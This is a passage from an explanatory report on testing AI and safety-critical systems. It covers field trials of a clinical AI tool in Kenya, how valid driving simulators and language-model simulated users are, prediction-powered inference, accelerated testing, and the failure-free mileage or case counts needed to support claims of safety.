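For the study, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. Across 39,849 visits, Korom and colleagues estimate that clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The diagnostic result amounts to about one fewer visit with an error in every 18. These figures come from a random sample of visits, which independent physicians rated without knowing who had used the tool. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

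The physicians judged the care from the clinicians' notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The researchers called patients eight days later, but only about 38% answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

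A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), made patients' health its main outcome. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

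These raw rates are hard to compare because the groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but 9% of the others. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool helped patients, though a useful benefit is still possible.

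Experts reviewed 2,000 of the visits and again rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly when clinicians had the tool. But the trial found no clear difference in whether patients received antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. The comparison may understate the tool's effect. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, at almost the same set of clinics, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the tool.

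Individual successes are compatible with such a result. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician who heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits the tool with helping her catch a defect she would otherwise have missed. One such case among thousands of visits could change a child's life while having little effect on the average.

Neither study also tested the same clinicians on staged cases, so it is unknown how much performance at Penda differs between staged cases and real patients. The results also may not apply elsewhere. The trial's researchers told the University of Birmingham, in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, that the tool still needs to be evaluated in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

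### When control is worth more than realism

A more realistic test is not always better, because realism makes some things harder to measure. Bean and colleagues could identify the symptoms participants left out only because they had written the scenarios and knew what each participant could have said. Researchers reading a log of real conversations can't tell which symptoms a user had but never mentioned.

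A controlled test can also include enough of the cases that matter, because the symptom company can give every volunteer a card describing an emergency. In real use, emergencies are rare, and the company would have to find out afterwards which consultations involved one. If it phoned everyone and only 38% answered, as at Penda, it would not know what happened to most of them, and people who had become seriously ill might be the least likely to answer.

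Controlled tests also make comparisons easier to interpret because everyone can receive the same cases, whereas the Kenyan trial had to adjust for differences between clinics. And a volunteer who makes the wrong decision about a card comes to no harm.

The company can often add the one realistic feature that matters and keep the test controlled. Penda discovered in its clinics that the tool slowed down under heavy use, but engineers could have found this earlier by sending it many requests at once. Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because a technical fault stopped the models from replying in time. That was reasonable in a comparison of advice, but the symptom company should also test what people do when the assistant stops responding halfway through an emergency.

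Bean and colleagues recommend starting with scenarios and moving to more realistic conditions only once the model succeeds. This order makes sense for the symptom assistant, because if volunteers can't get sound advice from it in a quiet room, the company has no good reason to try it on people who are ill. Field tests are then most useful for finding what the controlled tests missed and whether their results hold in real use.

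### Predicting the field result first

People can usually explain a field test's result in a way that fits what they already believed. The company can guard against this by writing down what it expects before it sees any field data. The Kenyan trial took a step in this direction. GeekWire's *PATH launches landmark AI study in Africa* quotes one of the trial's investigators naming the outcomes in advance, including unresolved symptoms, emergency admissions and deaths, and adding "I don't know the answer yet."

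The symptom company can go further and predict a number:

1. It chooses something that it can measure in the same way in both settings. Missed emergencies are too rare for a small field test, so it might use the share of people who see a doctor after the assistant advises them to do so within a day.
2. It runs the controlled test and writes down the field result it expects, with a range and the reasons for any difference it foresees.
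3. It decides what it will do if the result falls outside the range.
4. It runs a small field test with safeguards, follows up as many people as possible and compares the result with the prediction, both overall and for each group of users.
5. If the prediction fails, it looks for the cause, changes the controlled test and makes a new prediction for people who weren't in the first field test.

Suppose 240 of 300 volunteers in a controlled test, or 80%, say they would see a doctor. The company plans to follow up 200 real users who receive the same advice. If the test predicts real use well, the share who see a doctor should fall between about 73% and 87%, allowing for chance. If only 110 of the 200 users, or 55%, do so, the prediction has clearly failed. The company might learn from interviews that many couldn't get an appointment, a problem the volunteers didn't face. It could then have volunteers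 try to book one in the next controlled test.

The company shouldn't simply subtract 25 points from all its other results. People who put off seeing a doctor about a rash may still call an ambulance for crushing chest pain, and someone who readily books an appointment may be too embarrassed to call an ambulance. Even if a test correctly predicted what people do about mild symptoms, the company still has to find out how well its emergency cards predict what people do in an emergency.

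## Using simulated people, and checking them against real ones

The symptom company can't induce heart attacks in volunteers to study how they respond, and it can't recruit thousands of people every time it rewrites a question. Simulation helps with both problems. Testers can run far more cases than they could with volunteers, including situations too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a car. They can also repeat a case exactly after changing the system, whereas a volunteer who has seen it once will expect it the next time.

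How testers simulate people depends on the product. For a driverless car, a program can play the other road users. A *driver model* might set how hard the car in front brakes, based on records of ordinary driving, while a *pedestrian model* might estimate how likely someone is to step out at each gap in the traffic. In a *driving simulator*, a real person drives on a simulated road. For chatbots, a language model often plays the user. The tester gives it a goal and some facts, and it writes messages to the chatbot being tested.

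### Absolute and relative validity

A simulation has *absolute validity* for a measurement if it gives the same values as reality. It has *relative validity* if a change has an effect in the same direction as in reality, preferably of a similar size. Suppose drivers on a real road take 2.0 seconds to brake, or 2.6 seconds while talking on the phone. A simulator in which they take 1.5 and 2.1 seconds has relative validity, because the phone call adds 0.6 seconds in both settings. That is enough to show that phone calls are dangerous, but a company that used the simulator to decide when a car should warn its driver would set the warning half a second too late.

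*Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, by Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, covered 44 studies that compared simulated driving with driving on a road. About half found absolute or relative validity, and a third found neither. More realistic simulators weren't consistently more valid. An earlier review by Mullen and colleagues was more positive. Groeger and Murphy report in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* that only six of the 33 studies in that review showed absolute validity, but most reported some form of relative validity, which Mullen and colleagues considered sufficient for most research and training.

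Even these counts may be too high. *Establishing driving simulator validity* (Himmels, Weigl and colleagues, 2024) found that most studies declared a simulator valid because they found no statistically significant difference from the road. But a small study can easily miss a real difference. Himmels and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out any difference larger than a set margin.

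A simulator can also be valid for one measurement but not another. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, drivers took a placebo or one of two doses of THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis. The higher dose increased weaving within the lane similarly in both settings, from 19.6 to 22.1 centimetres on the road and from 20.3 to 23.3 in the simulator. The lower dose lengthened drivers' reaction times to speed changes by the car ahead from 2.75 to 3.70 seconds on the road, but only from 2.29 to 2.41 in the simulator, although this comparison involved few drivers.

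A simulator's averages can match those from real life even if it is no use for judging individuals. Groeger and Murphy had 30 drivers complete a road test with a professional assessor and drive two simulators, one built around a full-sized car and the other on a desktop. The two simulators gave similar results, but drivers who did badly in them didn't reliably make more mistakes on the road. With 30 drivers, only a correlation of about 0.36 or more would have been distinguishable from chance, so a weak link is still possible. Without better evidence, a company shouldn't use such a simulator to decide which safety drivers to hire.

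### The same average with more dangerous decisions

For pedestrians, Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021), in *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, compared a test track with two kinds of simulator. In each setting, 30 people watched two cars approach and stepped forward if they thought they could cross between them. The gaps lasted from one to five seconds. Nobody actually crossed, but the researchers calculated from each person's walking speed whether the second car would have hit them:

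| Setting | Gaps accepted | Share of accepted gaps that would have ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Test track | 47.5% | 3.8% |
| Room with images projected around the person | 45.0% | 11.5% |
| Virtual-reality headset | 36.0% | 2.8% |

People accepted a similar number of gaps in the projection room and on the track, but the share of crossings that would have ended in a collision was three times as large in the projection room. Comparing only the number of gaps accepted would miss this difference. On the track, people who took a short gap partly made up for it by starting early, often before the first car had fully passed. In the simulators, they started later. The collision figures come from only 11, 31 and 6 crossings, and the groups also differed, because the track was in Germany and both simulators were in France.

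Feldstein and Dyszak (2020), in *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments*, avoided that problem by testing the same 30 people in a real setting and with a headset. In the real setting, people judged an approaching car by how many seconds away it was. With the headset, they seemed to judge it by distance and ignore its speed. A headset test of how pedestrians respond to faster driverless cars could therefore lack even relative validity. Schneider and colleagues found a related difference. The cars' speed changed how many gaps people accepted in both simulators but had no clear effect on the track.

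### How closely language models match users

Users simulated by language models look realistic, and a tester who reads a few of their conversations may see nothing wrong. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps customers with flights or online orders. A language model normally plays the customer in each task. For the comparison, people played the customers instead, with GPT-5.2 as the agent.

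The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8% with one of them. Simulated customers tended to give more information at once, stay polite and cooperate when the agent made mistakes. GPT-4o, one of the older models, shows how large the differences could be:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
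| Are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues counted these features with word lists and text patterns, so the percentages are approximate. They also combined behaviour, task success and users' ratings into a score from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When they told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, it matched people more closely on some features, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

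The size and direction of the error can also depend on the task. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on the retail part of τ-bench. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of US participants. On the hardest tasks, where it had failed every simulated run, it succeeded with 30.8% of them.

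The surprising result on the hardest tasks may be partly due to chance. Seshadri and colleagues picked these tasks because the agent had failed all five runs, which can happen fairly easily even if its true success rate is 30%. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by chance, because the average success rate on retail tasks was about 68% with the same simulator.

The simulated users also matched real people less closely for some groups. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and human success, measured at each level of difficulty, was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A developer who relied on the simulation would have missed both the agent's lower success rate with the second group and the simulation's larger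 error for that group.

Newer models still differ from people. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that people gave 56% of the relevant information in their first message, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave much more. People also used far fewer words than any of the simulators. UserLM-2.0, a model trained to play users, came closest to how real conversations unfold. In *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), where users work with an assistant in a virtual world, simulated users wrote messages of about the right length but announced their next action in 23.8% of them, compared with 1.3% (2 of 154) of people's messages.

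Simulated users that write realistically may still behave unrealistically. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), letting simulators look up examples of a particular user's writing made the wording more realistic for 11 of 12 models, but didn't consistently make the way they gave feedback more realistic. Success at one task also may not carry over to another. In *HumanLM* (2026), 111 people wrote replies to a Reddit post and rated how closely three models had imitated them. The HumanLM model did best, but a version of it scored 46.9 in the customer-service comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the lowest of the four specialized simulators.

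A simulated patient who lists every symptom in the first message never tests whether the symptom assistant would ask about a missing one. A company that kept improving its assistant against such patients could end up with one that asks too few questions. The simulated patients in the Oxford study also chose the right level of care more often than real people did.

These comparisons are also limited because the people in both τ-bench studies were paid to play customers. A simulator that matched them perfectly might still behave differently from a customer whose own flight has been cancelled.

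### How to check a simulation

A simulator doesn't need to match people in every way. It needs to match them well enough for the decision the company wants to make, and the company can check this as follows:

1. It writes down the decision. To choose between two wordings of the same advice, the company only needs simulated users to favour the wording that works better with people. To estimate how many people will stay at home, it needs the right percentage. As Himmels, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity*, point out, the acceptable uncertainty depends on the risk that comes with the decision.
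2. It sets the largest difference it will accept. For a change in the colour of a button, ten percentage points might do. For emergency advice, they wouldn't.
3. It gives people and simulated users the same cases, with the same version of the assistant and the same scoring. The cases should include easy and difficult ones, and enough people from each group that matters.
4. It compares the averages, the spread of results and the kinds of failure. For a chatbot, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) also suggests comparing message length, vocabulary and grammatical errors, since an assistant has to understand users who make mistakes.
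5. It uses different people for improving the simulator and for the final check. Otherwise the simulator may match only the conversations that the developers used to adjust it.
6. It states where the match holds, including the tasks, user groups and model versions, and checks again before using the simulator for anything else.

The spread matters because the same average can come from very different behaviour. Suppose people stay at home in 10% of tests on each of ten emergency cards. A simulated user that always stays at home on one card and never on the others has the same average. The company would rewrite the advice for that one card, see the simulated failures disappear and release an assistant that still fails with nearly one person in ten.

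Testers should also check whether simulated users fail for the same reasons as real people. If real people stay at home because they are embarrassed to call an ambulance, but simulated users stay at home because they misread a medical word, using a simpler word will help only the simulated users.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper check for when the company is choosing between versions of the assistant. The company can compare all the versions with simulated users, have people complete a smaller set of tasks, and see whether the ranking stays the same.

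### Combining a few people with many simulated users

Even a biased simulator can make a small human study more precise, through a method called *prediction-powered inference*. The company averages the simulated results over many cases, then corrects that average by the mean difference between human and simulated results on the cases both completed.

Suppose the company writes 10,000 cards describing emergencies, and simulated users stay at home on 12% of them. The company picks 200 cards at random and gives each to a different volunteer. The volunteers stay at home on 30 of these cards, or 15%, while the simulated users stayed at home on 20 of them, or 10%. The simulated rate was five percentage points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 cards is 12% + 5% = 17%.

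This full correction isn't always the best one, because it also adds the simulator's random variation on the 200 matched cards. The company can instead give the simulated results a weight, *λ*:

estimate = *λ* × average of all simulated results + average of (human result − *λ* × simulated result) on matched cases

With *λ* = 0, the company ignores the simulation and gets 15%. With *λ* = 1, it gets the 17% above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the simulator is biased. The weight changes the estimate's precision.

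Call the standard deviation of the human results σ<sub>H</sub>, that of the simulated results σ<sub>S</sub>, and the correlation between them on matched cases ρ. If the company can run unlimited simulated cases, the average of all the simulated results has no sampling error. The remaining variance of the estimate, with *n* people, is

(σ<sub>H</sub>² − 2*λ*ρσ<sub>H</sub>σ<sub>S</sub> + *λ*²σ<sub>S</sub>²) / *n*

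The variance is smallest when *λ* = ρσ<sub>H</sub>/σ<sub>S</sub>, where it equals σ<sub>H</sub>²(1 − ρ²)/*n*, compared with σ<sub>H</sub>²/*n* without the simulation. With this weight, *n* people plus the simulation therefore give as precise an estimate as *n*/(1 − ρ²) people would alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calls this kind of figure the *effective sample size*.

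| Correlation | What 100 people are worth with the best weight | What they are worth with the full correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 278 | 250 |

The last column assumes that human and simulated results have the same spread. Giving a weak simulator full weight makes the study less precise than ignoring the simulator would.

In the example with 200 volunteers, suppose that on 12 cards both the volunteer and the simulated user stayed at home. The correlation is then 0.42 and the best weight is 0.5, which gives an estimate of 16%. This estimate is about as precise as one from 243 volunteers without any simulated users. With the full correction, it would be only as precise as one from the 200 volunteers alone, so the 10,000 simulated conversations would have added no precision.

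High correlations are hard to reach when each result is yes or no, because people who read the same card make different decisions. Suppose 5% of people would stay at home on half of the cards and 25% on the other half. Even if a simulator gave exactly the right percentage for every card, its predictions would have a correlation of only 0.28 with individual decisions. Using it with 100 real people would give an estimate about as precise as one from 109 real people alone. For this kind of outcome, simulation may save the company much less recruiting than it hopes.

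### When the correction can be trusted

The matched cards have to be a random sample of the cards that the simulated users complete. If the company gives people only the easy cards, it learns how wrong the simulator is on those and applies that correction to the hard ones. The company also must not have fitted the simulator to the same volunteers' answers, because the measured difference would then be too small.

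The formula also assumes the human results are independent, so it would overstate the value of ten cards from each of 20 volunteers. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) leaves repeated measurements from the same person to future work, and warns that its formulas become noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 human results.

With few people, the company can't estimate the best weight well, and a bad estimate can lose more precision than the simulation adds. *No Free Lunch* (2025) calculates that, for results with a bell-shaped distribution, the method starts to help when the correlation is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.2 with 27 people and 0.1 with 102.

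Rare failures are a bigger problem, because if none of the 200 volunteers stays at home, the company has no human failures to help it learn how the simulator goes wrong. So it can't use a million simulated conversations to show that real people miss fewer than 1 emergency in 1,000. The correction also makes the estimate fit the volunteers, who are reading about an emergency rather than having one.

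### Accelerated testing

Most simulated driving encounters are as uneventful as real ones, so random testing wastes nearly all its runs. *Accelerated testing* makes dangerous encounters more common and corrects for this afterwards. Testers build a model of how people drive, then change it so the simulated drivers brake harder or cut in more closely. They run the driverless car against these drivers and weight each result according to how often that behaviour would occur in the original model. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*.

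For example, suppose the driver ahead brakes very hard in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of these but never otherwise. The true rate is one crash per million encounters, so testers who wanted to see 50 crashes would need about 50 million ordinary runs. If they make the driver brake hard in half of all runs, they need only about 10,000. Hard braking is then 5,000 times as common as in real driving, so testers count each crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. This gives an estimate of 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01 crashes in 10,000 runs, or one per million.

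Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, did this with a model of human drivers based on 1.3 million miles of everyday driving. They cut testing time by a factor of 300 to 100,000 for a simulated driverless car following another vehicle. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) extends the method to drivers who cut in, and adds an automatic search for the best way to make their behaviour more dangerous.

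Speeding up the tests doesn't make the original model more accurate. If the model assumes that drivers brake very hard in 1 of 10,000 encounters, but real drivers do so in 1 of 2,000, the car will crash five times as often as the test predicts. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

The model is also likely to be least accurate for the rare behaviour that causes crashes. If something happens once in 10 million miles, 1.3 million miles of recorded driving has about a 12% chance of including an example. Testers therefore have to guess how often such things happen from the shape of the more ordinary data. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) replaces a single curve with several joined pieces, which can fit the recorded data more closely but doesn't make up for the missing examples.

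No weighting can correct for behaviour that is missing from the model. People may treat a driverless car differently from an ordinary one, for instance by cutting in front of it because they expect it to brake. Records of people driving among other people don't contain that reaction. If the model doesn't include it, testers won't see how the simulated car handles it, however many dangerous encounters they add.

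Testers can check part of the model on the road. The simulation that predicts crashes also predicts how often cars come too close to each other, which happens often enough to measure. If close encounters are twice as frequent as predicted, the crash estimate is suspect too. The crash estimate could still be wrong even if this prediction is right, because drivers who follow too closely every day may behave quite differently in the last second before a collision.

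## How much failure-free testing supports a claim of safety

Since simulated patients can't show that real people rarely stay at home in an emergency, the symptom company has to count what real people do. The formula for the upper bound also tells it how many cases it needs if none of them ends in failure. If *p* is the highest failure rate the company will accept, that number is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*

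To support a claim of fewer than 1 missed emergency in 1,000, the company needs 2,995 emergencies without a miss. Only one in 100 ordinary consultations is an emergency, so this takes about 300,000 consultations.

The company also has to find out what each person did. If it reached only 38% of users afterwards, as the researchers in Kenya did with patients, it would need about 790,000 consultations, even if the users it couldn't reach were no different from the rest.

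Collecting this evidence from real users can cause harm. If the assistant actually misses 1% of emergencies, about 30 people who needed urgent care would stay at home over the 300,000 consultations, unless the company noticed and stopped the test early.

### What one failure does to the number

If one of the 2,995 emergencies ends in a miss, the upper bound rises from 1 to about 1.6 per 1,000, and the company can no longer claim to meet its target. Supporting the same claim with one miss would take about 4,740 emergencies. In general, a test that allows *k* misses must be large enough that an assistant with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have *k* or fewer misses only 5% of the time.

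| Misses allowed | Emergencies needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 32% | 92% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 77% | Almost 100% |

The smallest test allows no misses, but it often rejects good products. An assistant with a tenth of the target miss rate would still fail it about one time in four. A company that expects its product to have half the target miss rate should plan for a much larger test.

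It also has to choose the row before testing starts. If it plans for no misses, sees one and then continues to 4,740 emergencies, an assistant right at the limit gets a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

### The calculation for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organization RAND, contains the best-known calculation of this kind. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so *p* = 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per mile. By the formula, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

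That is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. To estimate a rate to within a fraction *δ*, testers need to see about (1.96/*δ*)² failures. For a margin of 20%, that means 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Showing that driverless cars are safer than people takes longer still. If λ is the cars' true death rate and λ<sub>0</sub> the human one, the number of miles is

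*n* = λ × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (λ<sub>0</sub> − λ)²

where 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and 0.842 from a power of 80%. Cars that were 20% safer would need about 11 billion miles, and cars that were 5% safer would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for less severe outcomes, which are easier to measure because they happen more often:

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
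|---|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than the human one, if none occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That the rate is lower, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures depend on the human rate being fixed and exactly known. But that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a company that tested for a decade might face a stricter standard by the end than when it began.

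The report's formulas still hold, but its fleet figures are out of date. In 2016, Google had 55 driverless cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles.

### What driverless mileage can now show

Google's project became Waymo, a driverless taxi company that reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

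| Outcome | Fewer crashes than human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Crashes expected with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | About 3 | About 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | About 80 | About 437 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | About 183 | About 1,024 |

The last two columns follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. They show that its cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on these streets. Allowing for chance, three serious crashes are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.029 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. The human figure would have to be about seven times too high to erase the difference.

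Waymo produced this comparison itself, using crash reports that US regulators require and police records of human crashes. It publishes the data. A peer-reviewed article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. The human figure for injury crashes includes a correction for the 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes. The comparison adjusts for location but not for time of day, and it covers cities with little snow. It also measures the cars against all human drivers, including drunk ones, so it doesn't show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

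Claims about deaths are harder to support. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and at the 2013 national rate there would be only about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even if nobody had died, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost the same as the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. A single death would raise the bound to 1.75. The national rate also includes deaths on motorcycles and freeways, so it isn't the right standard for taxis on city streets. In the University of York article, Burton points out that any change to the software in principle restarts the count of miles.

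### Why some claims are out of reach

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. An aircraft computer may be required to fail less than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that one such computer would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and estimating a failure rate requires more than one failure.

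They also considered whether developers could test less by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experimental program, removing six faults cut the failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aircraft target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the faults that remain longest rarely cause a failure.

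Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. For an observer who knows nothing else about the system, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failure after *t*<sub>0</sub> clean hours is

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore 50%. By the same reasoning, a company that had seen 2,995 emergencies without a miss would have only a 23% chance of missing none of the next 10,000, which would take about a million consultations to encounter. The company could still meet the target, which would allow ten misses in those 10,000 emergencies.

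Statistical testing is still useful. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends it for the most critical software, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The symptom company's target of 1 in 1,000 is modest by comparison, so thousands of cases would be enough.

Butler and Finelli also identified an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a month but a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, testing to the aircraft standard would take only 16 days. Testers can speed up tests of the assistant's algorithm this way, but they can't speed up a person deciding whether a pain is serious.

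### Starting with evidence from elsewhere

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything the company knew before the test. With Bayesian statistics, the company can start with a degree of belief about the failure rate and update it with the results. But a full Bayesian analysis requires the company to assign a probability to every possible rate before the test. When the test produces few or no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of those probabilities that were chosen without evidence.

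*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs less. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 90% confident that the rate is at or below some goal. The method then finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs compatible with that statement. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a theorem that covers tests with and without failures. Suppose an assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most a less demanding limit *p*. After *n* cases without a failure, the assessor can be at least this confident in the claim:

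θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> / [θ(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

The theorem places the belief on pessimistic values. If the system meets the goal, the theorem assumes its rate is exactly ε, the worst value that still meets it. If the system doesn't meet the goal, the theorem assumes its rate is just above *p*, which is unacceptable but as hard as possible to detect.

For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues set *p* to the human death rate and ε to a rate 100 times lower. If they were 90% confident in the lower rate before testing, the cars would have to drive 69 million miles without a death, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With 10% confidence, the requirement would rise to 476 million miles.

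The symptom company could set ε at 1 missed emergency in 10,000, ten times better than its target. To be 95% confident that the target is met, it would need:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Emergencies without a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 5,710 |
| 50% | About 3,270 |
| 90% | About 830 |
| 95% | None |

The smaller test relies on the company's prior belief. In the last row, the company is already 95% confident that the assistant is ten times better than necessary, so it needs no further evidence. The method keeps the company from adding hidden optimism to its prior belief, but it can't check whether that belief is justified. With less than about 56% prior confidence, the company would need more emergencies than the zero-failure formula requires.

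A miss also increases the required testing more than in the earlier calculation. Suppose the company has 90% prior confidence and considers 1 in a million the lowest miss rate possible for any such assistant. One miss then raises the required number of emergencies from about 830 to about 7,660. The method now assumes that an assistant that meets the goal has this lowest rate, because a miss would then be least likely and would count heavily against the company's original belief.

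Justifying 90% confidence is difficult. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a stop. The company could similarly add a fixed rule that advises users to call an ambulance if they report crushing chest pain. Engineers can prove that the rule works, but not that users will mention the pain or call.

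A good record with earlier products gives only limited support to a claim that the next one is safe. Littlewood and Strigini show that if *n* earlier products all succeeded and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The symptom company would need eight successful, closely comparable products to reach 90%. To show by testing that each of those products missed at most 1 emergency in 10,000, the company would have needed about 30,000 emergencies per product.

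The company's records must also distinguish kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a safety monitor that can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene. They found that when records show how many failures occurred but not which kind, even assessors who try to be cautious can make dangerously optimistic claims. In the symptom company's records, "wrong advice" could mean a needless ambulance or a missed emergency.

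### Extrapolating from near misses

Cars come close to colliding far more often than they collide. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that a count of near misses doesn't by itself show how likely a crash is. Testers can estimate that likelihood with *extreme value theory*, the statistics of unusually large or small values. They measure how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones and extend the curve to the point of impact.

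As a simplified example, suppose that in a million miles a fleet comes within 1 second of a collision 1,000 times, within 0.75 seconds 200 times and within 0.5 seconds 40 times. Each time the gap shrinks by a quarter-second, the count falls to a fifth of what it was. If that pattern continued, the fleet would come within 0.25 seconds 8 times and collide 1.6 times. Testers could then estimate the collision rate without waiting for a collision.

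The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of the near misses. If the number of near misses fell to a tenth with each quarter-second below 0.5 seconds, perhaps because the car brakes harder when a collision is close, the estimate would drop from 1.6 collisions to 0.4. The method would greatly underestimate crashes that have no near misses leading up to them, such as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian and drives on at full speed.

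*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* shows how hard the extrapolation is to check. The 2024 study applied the method to data from Waymo's sensors but had no reliable record of crashes to compare against, so the researchers checked the model against near misses instead. It predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. Burton also mentions extreme value theory as a way to get more countable events, but says that other evidence has to confirm its assumptions.

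*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a proposal to use the method to estimate how often an automatic braking system would brake without reason. The method suits missed emergencies less well. The company could measure how long people hesitate before calling an ambulance, but someone who thinks their pain isn't severe may stay at home without hesitating.

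### Using less severe outcomes as proxies

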